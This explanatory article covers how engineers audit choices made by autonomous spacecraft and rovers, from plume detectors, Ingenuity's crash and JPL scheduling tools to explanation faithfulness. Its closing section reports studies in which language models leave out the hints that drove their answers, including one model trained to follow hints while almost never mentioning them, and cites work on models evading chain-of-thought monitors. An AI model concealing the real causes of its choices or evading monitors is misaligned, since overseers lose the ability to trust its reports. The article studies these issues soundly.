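| Chance that a misset detector finds nothing in ten looks | 86% | 98% |
| Chance that the detector is misset, before the looks | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the detector is misset, after the looks | **41%** | **7%** |

The telemetry is the same in both columns. Ten empty looks are expected if plumes are rare, but surprising if plumes are common, in which case a misset detector becomes a serious possibility. The auditor's conclusion about the detector therefore depends on how common people thought plumes were before the spacecraft arrived. Only Voyager 2 has flown past Triton, in 1989, so scientists could reasonably disagree about which column to use. An auditor should report the results for a range of beliefs. With these numbers, a misset detector becomes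 the more likely explanation only if plumes are present in more than about a third of looks.

The assumption that the looks are independent matters just as much, because a real plume might last for the whole flyby. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a plume is active throughout all ten looks and a 70% chance that there is none. Ten empty looks would then raise the chance of a misset detector only from 5% to about 6%, because the most likely explanation is that there was no plume to find. The factor graph that Castano and colleagues describe can handle this because it includes the chance that a plume starts or stops between looks, but someone still has to estimate that chance.

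A little extra evidence can help more than a better model. Suppose the spacecraft returns one of the ten pictures, chosen at random, and scientists see a plume that the detector missed. If the looks are independent, the chance that the detector is misset rises from 41% to about 72% if plumes are common, and to about 26% if they are rare. If plumes are common but the picture shows none, the chance falls only to about 35%.

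The spacecraft could also return, in a few bytes, the threshold the detector was using. Engineers could check it against the value they had sent without knowing anything about plumes, but this check would not reveal a wrongly set camera. In 2023, Castano and colleagues expected future spacecraft to return compact snapshots of the planner's state, which would leave engineers with less to infer.

The method can weigh only the explanations included in the model. If frost on the lens had blurred every picture but the model did not include frost, the calculation would divide the probability among the other explanations and might give a misset detector a very high probability. Engineers should therefore also check how well the most probable explanation fits the data, because all the included explanations may fit poorly.

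### Ingenuity's last flight

The Mars helicopter Ingenuity crashed on its 72nd and last flight, on January 18, 2024, and investigators had to reconstruct what happened from sparse data. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) notes that they had no black box and no eyewitnesses. The crash did not result from a scientific choice, but auditors trying to reconstruct such a choice face a similar problem.

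Data from the flight show that Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered, took pictures and began to descend after 19 seconds. It navigated by tracking features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features in the smooth sand. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. The team regained contact the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed severe damage to the rotor blades. In late February, Perseverance photographed the helicopter from a distance, with part of a blade lying about 15 metres from the helicopter.

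The investigators concluded that poor navigation data probably led Ingenuity to land while moving sideways too fast. According to JPL's *Ingenuity's Hard Landing*, the helicopter hit the slope of a sand ripple and tipped sharply, which overloaded the spinning blades. All four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so violently that the rest of one blade tore off, and the rotor drew so much power that the radio link failed.

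Some parts of this account have stronger evidence than others. Flight data from before the helicopter hit the ground show the navigation problem. The sideways speed at landing is inferred from photographs taken afterwards. The order in which things broke is less certain still. According to SpaceNews, the limited telemetry was not enough to establish the order, and fatigue or earlier damage might have broken the blades before touchdown. The blades would be broken in either case, so their condition does not show whether they broke before touchdown.

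Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot for the first half of its mission, told a scientific meeting in December 2024 that the root cause was poor navigation over bland terrain, possibly made worse by steep slopes. JPL was more cautious in its written account, saying that several scenarios fit the data and that the team considers this one the most likely, without giving a probability. The wreck stayed where it was and another robot could photograph it, so the investigators also had physical evidence that an auditor of a missed plume would lack.

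## Explaining a choice against what scientists asked for

Replay and inference can both produce a trace, a step-by-step account of what the software did. To explain a choice, a reviewer also needs to know the intent people gave the machine beforehand. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) describes an imagined spacecraft that skips further observations of plumes and collects more magnetometer data. A trace would show both steps but not whether they made sense. The scientists had asked for more than 15 hours of magnetometer readings and for observations of any plumes at particular sun angles, and the spacecraft had reached its storage limit for images. A reviewer who knows this can see that the spacecraft moved on to a goal it could still work toward.

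The same trace could point to a mistake if the scientists had ranked plumes above everything else. In that case, perhaps the spacecraft should have deleted some less valuable pictures to make room.

### How people state their intent

For their imagined mission to Neptune and Triton, Castano and colleagues designed tools that record intent as a set of campaigns. Each campaign has four parts:

- Goals describe a desired state or activity, such as watching one place on Triton for plumes. A goal can depend on another, so that the spacecraft takes close-ups only if it detects a plume.
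- Measures of progress define success. If the scientists want at least ten plumes, each one observed could count as 10%.
- Uncertainties describe what might vary, such as the number of plumes, the length of an activity or the chance of a camera fault.
- Relationships between goals include their priorities, which determine whether the spacecraft should interrupt a map to photograph a plume.

Missions do not currently record these relationships explicitly, according to Castano and colleagues. People work them out by talking to each other. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), Chan, Argueta and colleagues interviewed ten people who operated Curiosity, Perseverance or both. They found that intent forms gradually, through many exchanges between scientists and engineers, and that it is hard to get operators to state it. Some of the most important jobs were largely about translating between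 the two groups, and the missions created several of them only months after operations began.

Perseverance's team keeps a written record of some of this reasoning. *Science Intent Capture Architecture for Science Planning on The Mars 2020 Mission* (Schnadt, Stack Morgan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which scientists' questions about a campaign or location are recorded as goals. Each task under a goal specifies a feature to observe, the technique to use and why the observation would help answer the question. Planners attach goals and tasks to activities in the plan, and scientists can later see them alongside the images. The system addresses a weakness that Gaines and colleagues found in Curiosity's reports, which did not always make clear how an activity related to the campaign's aims.

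The rover's planner does not use these reasons, and the plan file has no field for a scientific purpose. Software can also drop some detail when it prepares the file. James Hazelrig explained in a 2025 JPL talk that one onboard activity can group several of the team's activities, each with its own permitted times. The software originally let the group run only at times permitted for every activity in it. The science and instrument teams found this too strict and accepted a looser rule that should still work 99% of the time. An observation slightly outside the times its scientists requested may therefore be a result of the looser rule rather than a fault.

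### When the machine meets the written goal

A machine can do everything the plan requires and still miss what the scientists wanted. Suppose they want to film dust devils at about 13:30, when they expect the most activity. They allow the movie to start at any time between 11:00 and 14:00, because a wide range makes it easier to schedule. The planner starts it at 11:00, and the movie shows no dust devils.

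The planner receives no input showing that the scientists wanted a later time. The team does not use the software's preferred-time feature on Mars, so the planner defaults to the earliest permitted time. Hazelrig said that operators learn to expect their activities to start as early as allowed nine times out of ten, even when this wastes energy.

A reviewer with only the plan file would conclude that the planner had done what the scientists asked. If the team had also written the task "film dust devils near their daily peak", the reviewer could see that the movie missed its purpose and trace the problem to the start times people entered, which the planner followed correctly.

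Measures of progress can fail in the same way. A spacecraft could reach its target of ten plumes by photographing ten small ones from the same group of vents, even if the scientists had hoped to compare different regions of Triton. The campaign would show 100% progress without answering its main question.

The reviewer should rely on reasons that people wrote down before the machine acted, because a scientist who has seen an empty movie might sincerely but wrongly remember having insisted on the early afternoon. Nobody may have settled on a time, since intent often develops during planning. In that case, the reviewer should report that the request was incomplete rather than invent a preference and say the planner violated it.

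### Why a missing activity is harder to explain

Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, describe Crosscheck, a tool JPL built to show why the scheduler left out an activity. They point out that a missing activity is usually harder to diagnose than a misplaced one. If a colour panorama appears in the schedule at midnight, someone probably forgot to require daylight. If the panorama is missing, the user has no schedule entry to inspect, and the cause may be several requirements that are reasonable on their own but impossible to satisfy together.

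Crosscheck first reruns the scheduler on shortened versions of the plan to find the point at which the activity became impossible. Suppose a movie is sixteenth in order of priority. Crosscheck tries to schedule it with only about half of the higher-priority activities in the plan. If the movie fits, the obstacle is among the activities left out, and if it doesn't, the obstacle is among those included. By repeatedly halving the range, Crosscheck finds the obstacle in about four reruns, compared with as many as 15 if it added the activities one at a time.

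This search works because the scheduler never moves an activity after placing it, so each addition usually leaves less room for the movie. But some activities make later ones possible, as when an observation may require the rover to stow its drill first. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the shortened plan includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it.

Crosscheck then finds which constraints conflict. For each constraint, it works out when the activity could run. It checks the constraints individually, then in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest combination that leaves no possible time.

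The lost dust-devil movie described earlier shows how this works. The drive ended late, at 13:20, and the mosaic then used the mast until 14:00. Suppose also that the movie could start no earlier than 12:30, that it had to follow the drive, and that the mast was free until the mosaic began.

| Constraint (invented times) | When the 20-minute movie could start |
|---|---|
| Permitted start times | 12:30 to 13:50 |
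| Must follow the drive | 13:20 or later |
| Needs the mast | Up to 13:00, or from 14:00 |

The planner could satisfy any two of these constraints but not all three, so a person checking them one or two at a time would find no conflict. Agrawal and colleagues report that in realistic plans they never found a smallest conflicting set with more than three constraints.

The team could fix this conflict by letting the movie start ten minutes later, allowing it to run before the drive, or moving the mosaic. Crosscheck identifies the constraints to change, but the 2020 version left the user to decide how. Agrawal and colleagues listed offering specific suggestions as future work. Even with suggestions, planners would need to know why each constraint was there. Extending the 13:50 limit would be sensible if someone had set it out of habit, but a later movie might be useless if dust devils usually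 died down by then.

An activity can also fail after it passes these checks, because the rover lacks energy, would draw too much power or could not warm a mechanism in time. An energy shortage may have no single cause, so Crosscheck lists everything that used energy before a chosen time. In one example, warming the parts needed for driving used about 836,000 joules, and warming the arm used another 583,000. A planner might save energy by moving one of those activities to a warmer part of the day.

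The list can also mislead. If the battery was full at 10:00, nothing the rover did before then could explain a shortage at noon, but the 2020 version would still list those earlier activities. Agrawal and colleagues planned to correct this.

JPL tested Crosscheck in weekly sessions with the science planners who would use it. The planners could usually tell what to change from the tool's short notes, although people without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar. The tool's developers gathered this feedback informally and did not report how well the same planners diagnosed failures without it.

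### Using the tools with the onboard planner

Crosscheck explains schedules that Copilot, Perseverance's scheduling software on Earth, produces before uplink. Copilot uses the same underlying method as the onboard planner. Connell and colleagues write that the team would rather discover an impossible activity on Earth, while there is still time to change the plan, than on Mars.

Checking the schedule in Crosscheck before uplink doesn't prevent every loss. In the example, the team expected the drive to end at 13:00, so Crosscheck would have shown room for the movie. The conflict appeared only when the drive ran late. Agrawal and colleagues proposed also using Crosscheck to analyse what had happened on the rover, once the onboard planner was in use.

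Connell and colleagues describe the SP Dashboard, a tool for reviewing schedules that have already run. It shows how the schedule changed during the day, down to individual activities, together with diagnostic data and the settings people sent for each activity. A reviewer can therefore compare what the planner did with the instructions in the plan file. The dashboard can also display results from SSim, a simulator built from real flight software. SSim starts from the rover's last known state and simulates the activities and any rescheduling.

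SSim's explanation of a missing observation may differ from what happened on Mars. It estimates battery charge and heating from predictions, and it may build a new schedule at a different time than the rover does because a simulated activity takes more or less time than the real one. Hazelrig also described workarounds, hidden from users, in how the onboard planner handles heat, which can occasionally make the rover's behavior seem physically impossible.

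Ground tools also add constraints that no scientist requested. In early operations, they added rules to every plan to preserve the order of activities and limit how far each could shift in the schedule. They also add heating when a small delay could otherwise cause the planner to drop an activity. So a reviewer who finds the constraint that blocked an observation should also find out whether a scientist, an engineer or a tool added it. If a tool had added the rule that the movie must follow the drive, the scientists might have been happy to drop it.

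### Comparing the result with a prediction set

Crosscheck explains one schedule at a time. Castano and colleagues designed tools that compare a flyby with its many acceptable outcomes, using a prediction set, which is the set of outcomes simulated before uplink. JPL based this research partly on Copilot and Crosscheck.

Software builds the set by choosing values at random from the uncertainties people have stated. One simulated flyby might have two plumes and a working camera, while another has no plumes and a camera that resets. The software runs the planner in each simulated flyby and records the outcome. It may do this thousands of times, so it groups similar outcomes into clusters, for example by which goals the spacecraft achieved.

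When the real data arrive, operators look for the cluster that matches best. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Outcome | Simulations out of 10,000 | Is part of the map missing? |
|---|---:|---|
| Full map, no plume detected | 6,000 | No |
| Plume detected and photographed | 3,000 | Yes |
| Camera reset, no plume detected | 1,000 | Yes |

If the real map has a missing strip, the first cluster doesn't match. Among the remaining simulations, three in four involve a plume. But if the spacecraft also returned an event record of a camera reset and none of a plume, the third cluster would be the best match.

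Operators can also use clusters to find faults they would miss using the full set of simulations. Suppose the battery ends the flyby with a charge between 50% and 90% across all 10,000 simulations, but between 70% and 80% in the matching cluster. A real charge of 55% would look normal compared with the full set but suspiciously low compared with the cluster. The proposed tools also list unexpected event records and expected ones that operators did not receive.

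One cluster will always be nearest, even when none matches well, so the team should decide in advance how large a difference needs investigation. A poor match might mean that the spacecraft has a fault or that the simulations left something out. Simulations can also miss rare events by chance. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in any of 10,000 simulations.

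A close match doesn't show that the planner chose well. If the detector mistook noise for a plume, the result could fall into the plume cluster even though the photographs showed nothing. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023) suggests replacing "nominal" with "in family", meaning that a result resembles the expected ones. Operators in JPL's research instinctively compared predictions with results, but needed help finding the relevant predictions.

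Hazelrig explained that Perseverance's team originally considered simulating many possible outcomes for everyday planning, but now simulates the most likely one and responds to problems as they arise. Daylight, shared mechanisms and the required order of activities already limit what the rover can do in a sol. The team also doesn't allow plans in which the rover might either drive or drill depending on events. A spacecraft making a brief flyby has less opportunity to correct a bad outcome, so a large set of predictions would be more valuable there.

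### The 2021 user study

Castano and colleagues tested their proposed tools in a small exercise at JPL. Six people played the operations team for the imagined Neptune mission. Two of them, a scientist and an autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The other four came from JPL flight projects and worked as a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer.

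The tools were click-through prototypes, mock-ups of screens without working software behind them. A facilitator operated them at the participants' request, which encouraged people to say what information they wanted and why. Over three days, participants first chose their goals, then examined detailed simulations and approved a plan, and finally analysed the data the imaginary spacecraft returned.

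The exercise began with the discovery of an unexpected plume on Triton. Observing the plume again would conflict with the existing plan, and it might have stopped by the time the spacecraft returned. The researchers guided the participants towards a plan in which the spacecraft would photograph the plume only if the onboard software found it still active.

The spacecraft found the plume and photographed it. The researchers then introduced a camera reset, so the spacecraft could photograph only the lower-priority feature in the original plan. The software appeared to have ignored the scientists' ranking. The researchers wanted to know whether participants would still trust the system after such a surprise.

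The researchers recorded the discussions, collected written responses and grouped related comments into themes. Participants generally completed the tasks, but the order in which they received predictions caused a problem. At first they had only rough estimates, so they assumed the spacecraft could not make all three observations they wanted and argued about which to give up. Later, 10,000 simulations showed a 2% chance of getting all three.

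The scientists wished they had known earlier about even a 2% chance, since they might have looked for changes that would make that outcome more likely. One scientist imagined a team arguing for a month before learning that all three observations were possible. Castano and colleagues concluded that teams should have access to more of the detailed simulations at the start.

The simulations also changed how scientists negotiated. One scientist agreed to add a new observation, then saw the chance of completing their own fall from almost 100% to 70%. The scientist felt that this compromised the original observation, and the group discussed other ways to reach a compromise. The scientist later said they would have pushed harder if anything had indicated that the original plumes were very important and that the spacecraft could not photograph them again. A later reviewer could not have learned from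 a ranking alone whether an observation was replaceable.

Some participants also questioned the percentages, because these depended on models of a little-known part of the solar system. The autonomy engineer suggested the team could improve the models as the mission went on.

In conventional planning, scientists argue about which observations to remove until the rest fit. In the exercise, they kept more observations in the plan and argued about their order. The autonomy engineer said that the highest-priority observations would almost certainly happen and the lowest almost certainly wouldn't, but nobody could know exactly where the cutoff would fall until the spacecraft carried out the plan.

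When the data returned, the participants compared them with the clusters of predictions. One engineer thought that while operators waited for the planner's full record, the clusters could help them work out what it had probably chosen. The autonomy engineer relied mostly on a timeline and warning messages, and made little use of a diagram of how tasks were connected. Castano and colleagues thought the diagram might be more useful for complicated plans, and that larger plans would need better ways to group outcomes.

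The study was useful for improving the design, but it was not a strong test of the explanations. It involved one fairly simple scenario, there was no comparison group, and a third of its participants were from the research team. Since the researchers had introduced the camera reset themselves, they knew the correct explanation and could have scored the participants' answers. They reported themes from the discussions instead, so the results do not show how often participants correctly explained the spacecraft's behaviour.

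### Whether explanations improve judgement

JPL ran a harder exercise in 2022 with eight scientists and operators. It included two simulated flybys of Triton and two full sessions analysing returned data. Participants had to make sense of competing goals, conflicting instruments and several faults. JPL reported that the tools supported the work and helped users gain trust in the software. In their 2023 summary, Castano and colleagues said that operators could "confidently interpret the autonomy's decisions". They cited Rossi, Stegun Vaquero and colleagues (2023), *Workflows, user interfaces, and algorithms for operations of autonomous spacecraft*, for the details.

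The 2023 research found that "why" meant different things to people in different roles. A scientist might ask why an observation lost its place in the schedule, while a power engineer might ask what had drained the battery. JPL therefore designed the Downlink Inspector, which shows each task's priority, the order in which the planner scheduled the tasks, when each one could run and which other tasks affected its resources. JPL also recommended that missions appoint an autonomy engineer who understands both the software and the scientists' intent.

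Operators' confidence is valuable only if their interpretations are correct. An operator who trusts a clear but mistaken explanation may stop looking for a fault. To test for this, researchers could give two groups the same simulated data, provide explanations to only one group, and make some of those explanations wrong. They would then ask every participant what caused the spacecraft's behaviour and how sure they were. A good explanation tool would help participants give more correct answers without leading them to accept the wrong explanations. If the group with explanations became more confident but no more accurate, the tool could make an audit worse.

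An experiment of this kind would be practical. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski (2022) ran a controlled laboratory study with 31 participants to evaluate trust in Playbook and its ease of use. Playbook is a NASA tool that lets astronauts schedule their own work.

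## Where after-the-fact explanations of machine choices fail

An explanation can be convincing but wrong, so machine learning researchers distinguish its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the choice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a computer's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false account of how the computer reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst combination of the two qualities, because the judge will act on the account.

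Crosscheck avoids much of this danger because it reruns the scheduler to find the conflict it reports. The danger is greater with learned models such as neural networks, because nobody wrote their rules or can simply read them.

### Two reasons for one rock

Suppose a rover carries a neural network that picks targets for its laser. Engineers trained the network on pictures in which scientists had marked the rocks they wanted. After a drive, the network picks a slab that is both the palest rock in the picture and the closest to the centre. A geologist thinks the network picked the slab because it was pale, an engineer thinks it did so because the slab was central, and the record fits both explanations.

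Brightness can hint at a rock's minerals, so the geologist's reason sounds better, but the network could have learned to favour the centre of the picture without learning any geology. Planners tend to aim the camera at ground that looks promising, so the rocks that scientists marked in the training pictures may usually have been near the centre.

The engineers need to replay the choice on Earth with one factor changed, because more telemetry from that sol would not settle the argument. In one rerun they darken the slab and leave it where it is, and in another they keep it pale but swap it with a dull rock at the edge of the picture.

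| Slab darkened, still central | Slab still pale, moved to the edge | What the reruns support |
|---|---|---|
| Network picks another rock | Network picks the slab | It was bright |
| Network picks the slab | Network picks another rock | It was near the centre |
| Network picks another rock | Network picks another rock | It had to be both |
| Network picks the slab | Network picks the slab | Either was enough, or neither mattered |

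In the last case the engineers need another rerun, with the slab both darkened and moved. If the network now drops the slab, either property alone was enough to get it picked. If the network still picks the slab, both explanations were wrong, and the cause may be something nobody had proposed, such as the slab's texture.

The edited pictures can mislead too. The network might reject a darkened slab because it resembles a shadow, or because it resembles nothing in the training pictures. The engineers should therefore try several kinds of edit. If the rover hasn't moved, it could also turn its camera a few degrees and photograph the same rocks again, which would shift the slab's position in the picture without altering the slab.

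An archive of past choices would help show whether the machine chose a rock for its paleness or its central position only if it included enough scenes in which the palest rock was away from the centre. If pale rocks were nearly always central, we would learn little more from a thousand choices than from one. With AEGIS this question would hardly arise, because the target profile shows whether brightness and location affect the choice.

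### How to measure faithfulness

Asking geologists to rate the network's explanations would measure only how plausible they are. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with a good geologist's reasons has the same flaw, and would fail completely when the network had made a bad choice for bad reasons.

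They also warn against judging explanations by whether users perform better with them. They imagine software that explains a model's answers by highlighting random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

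Researchers can test an explanation more directly by removing parts of the input, as with the darkened slab. If the explanation is correct, the choice should change when they remove the parts identified as important and stay the same when they remove only the parts identified as unimportant.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures calculated over many choices. Consistency is how often cases that receive the same explanation receive the same decision. Sufficiency is how often cases that an explanation fits receive the same decision, even if the software explained some of them differently.

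Suppose an explanation tool reports that the network accepted 50 rocks "because brightness was above 0.8", and the network did accept 49 of them, so consistency is 98%. But the network accepted only 120 of the 200 archived rocks brighter than 0.8, so sufficiency is 60%. The explanation is incomplete because brightness alone cannot account for the network's choices.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation of a complicated model will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. They would rather know how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. A mission might find that its explanations are mostly faithful for sunlit bedrock but much less faithful for terrain in long evening shadows, and could then rely on them only in the first case.

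People also have reasons to prefer a convincing explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that people explain things to justify and persuade, as well as to teach or to find what went wrong, and it treats trying to make AI explanations plausible as an ethical issue. A team that has to defend its use of laser time would naturally prefer to say that a target was chosen because it was bright than because it was in the middle.

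### The argument for models people can read

The simplest way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to use a model that people can understand without a separate explanation. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them.

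She first argues that a complicated model is not necessarily more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as a person's age and number of past crimes, simple models often do about as well. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Understanding the results helped the team more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about them. She also reports that a model with three rules predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by American courts that needs more than 130 inputs.

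Images from Mars are a harder case because a single pixel means very little. Rudin's premise supports the simple ranking in AEGIS, which uses meaningful quantities such as size and brightness. It gives less support to the earlier step of outlining rocks, where a learned model might find some that AEGIS misses. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but argues that developers can build some interpretability into deep learning models without losing accuracy.

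The second premise is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users may not know when. Even one that always agrees might use different information. When journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, it depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

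This premise is a strong argument against explanations that only imitate the network, but it doesn't rule out every explanation. If engineers darken the slab and the network chooses another rock, they have learned something true about that choice, even though they couldn't build a copy of the network from what they learned.

Rudin also argues that people have trouble combining a black box's output with information the model lacks. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so judges must allow for it themselves, but she suspects that many don't know it is left out. Scientists on a rover mission could face the same difficulty with a neural network. If orbital data showed that dust covered the pale rocks ahead, they would not know how far the network's scores already allowed for it. With an AEGIS profile, they could reduce the weight on brightness.

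Her last premise is that a black box with an explanation gives people more to get wrong. If clerks mistype 1% of COMPAS entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. Anyone looking for a fault must also examine two models, the black box and the one that explains it. Typing errors matter less on a rover, where software computes most of the inputs.

The main reply, made in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, is that readable models cannot adequately represent many interesting real problems. The paper cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if nobody can interpret it. For an explorer, the equivalent would be to use whichever model finds the most interesting rocks. But a mission would have trouble showing that the opaque model was better, because it cannot count the discoveries it missed as doctors can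 count the patients who recover.

Choosing where to drive is closer to medicine than choosing what to study is, because the outcome provides evidence of whether the choice was right. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) describes a learned model that estimates which ground a rover can cross. Its developers adapted a large vision model trained on pictures from Earth, using about 43,000 images and 45 km of driving data from Perseverance. The rover's contact with the ground provides evidence of what it can cross, but no sensor provides similar evidence of what scientists will find interesting.

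Others question the idea of a readable model. *No silver bullet* objects that the term "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition, and argues that such models need explaining too. Anyone can read the 22 weights in PIXL's carbonate rule, for example, but even the rule's makers found them hard to understand. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise regard interpretability as a claim that developers must test. They cite attention, a part of many language models that shows how heavily the model weights each word. Researchers had treated attention as an explanation of the model's reasoning until other studies cast doubt on that.

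A mission can use different kinds of model for different parts of the task. A neural network could find the rocks, including the shadowed ones, and a weighted sum could then rank them. Reviewers might not be able to explain why the network outlined a particular rock, but they could see the outline in the picture and recalculate the ranking.

### Scoring what each input contributed

If a mission lets a network make the whole choice, its engineers may use feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For a picture, the result is often a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the highest-scoring pixels.

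SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's effect over every possible order. Suppose the network would give the slab a score of 0.2 if it were neither bright nor central, 0.5 if it were only bright, 0.4 if it were only central, and 0.9 if it were both. Brightness adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 0.4. Position adds 0.2 or 0.4, so its attribution is 0.3. The two attributions add up to the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9.

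The higher attribution for brightness doesn't show that brightness decided the choice. The slab needed both properties to win if the next best rock scored 0.6, but either one would have been enough if that rock scored 0.3. The attributions are the same in both cases because they cover only the slab's score, not the scores of the other rocks.

Saliency maps omit even more, because they show where the network found its evidence but not how it used it. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture in which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Similarly, a map that highlighted the slab would not show whether the network had responded to its brightness, texture or position. Some maps depend surprisingly little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's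 weights with random numbers, and some methods still produced much the same map.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that any attribution method that is "complete" and "linear" can fail to do better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the real input and its output for a baseline, such as an average rock. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and adds up how the output responds. The result requires only a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

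An invented example shows how this can happen. Two networks score the same slab, which differs from the baseline only in brightness.

| Brightness | Score from network A | Score from network B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 (the slab) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both methods attribute +0.30 to brightness in both networks, because the score rises from 0.40 to 0.70. A reviewer might infer that a slightly darker slab would have scored lower. That is true of network A but false of network B, which scores highest at a brightness of 0.8. The reviewer cannot tell from the attribution which network the rover has.

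The reviewer could find out by running the network once with the brightness set to 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once people have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. The theorem shows only that attribution can fail, so a map may still suggest which factors to change in the reruns.

### Why a language model's reasons may not be its causes

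A language model can explain its choice in fluent sentences, which makes its explanations unusually plausible. But it produces them like any other text, by predicting likely words. If an operator asks why it chose a rock, it can give a good geological reason because it has learned how geologists write, whether or not that reason affected the choice.

A language model can misdescribe how it did simple arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One set of calculations approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers checked their account by altering parts of the model and observing the effects, but they reported that their method gave satisfying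 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so the text can influence the result, but it can still omit the decisive factor. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

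Comparing results with and without the hint is the same test as darkening the slab, and it reveals a cause that someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. The model learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most settings its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

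Models contradict themselves less often when the prompt contains no planted hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These figures count only contradictions, so a model that gave consistent answers for reasons it didn't state would look faithful.

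Written reasoning is more informative when the model cannot reach its answer without it. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the behaviour they wanted to detect, and the models had to work through the steps in their visible text. An auditor could therefore put more trust in a written calculation of whether an arm can reach a rock than in a sentence on why the rock looks interesting, since the model might judge its interest from the image without writing out any steps.

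The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates vary so much between models and tests that none would apply directly to an explorer. A mission team would have to repeat the tests on the model it planned to use, with pictures and instructions like those the model would receive in flight.

### AI Space Cortex

In *AI Space Cortex*, Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) describe an experimental system that lets a language model make this kind of scientific choice. They designed it for a lander on an icy moon such as Europa, where radiation and limited battery power would leave little time to wait for instructions. A lander there might be able to contact Earth for only about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit.

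The system's camera photographs the surface, and a vision model called SAM divides the picture into separate objects, sometimes hundreds. Simple filters remove those that are the wrong size, too close together, out of the arm's reach or apparently man-made. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that can also analyse images, then ranks the remaining sites, gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10 and writes a justification. The arm presses a pointed force probe into the promising sites to test whether the material is soft enough to scoop.

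In a test at JPL, the system considered seven sites on a square metre of simulated ground. The published description places only six of them in groups, with three in the lowest (scores of 1 to 3), two in the middle and one at the top (a score of 8). The probe sank 67 mm at one site and less than 2 mm at each of the other six. The arm scooped a sample from the soft site, and the run took about 8 minutes and 40 seconds.

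An auditor would struggle to tell from this account how well GPT-4o chose. According to the description, the arm probed only the sites in the middle and top groups, but the results list a depth for all seven. The text also doesn't match the scores to the depths, so readers cannot tell whether GPT-4o's top-rated site was the one that proved soft.

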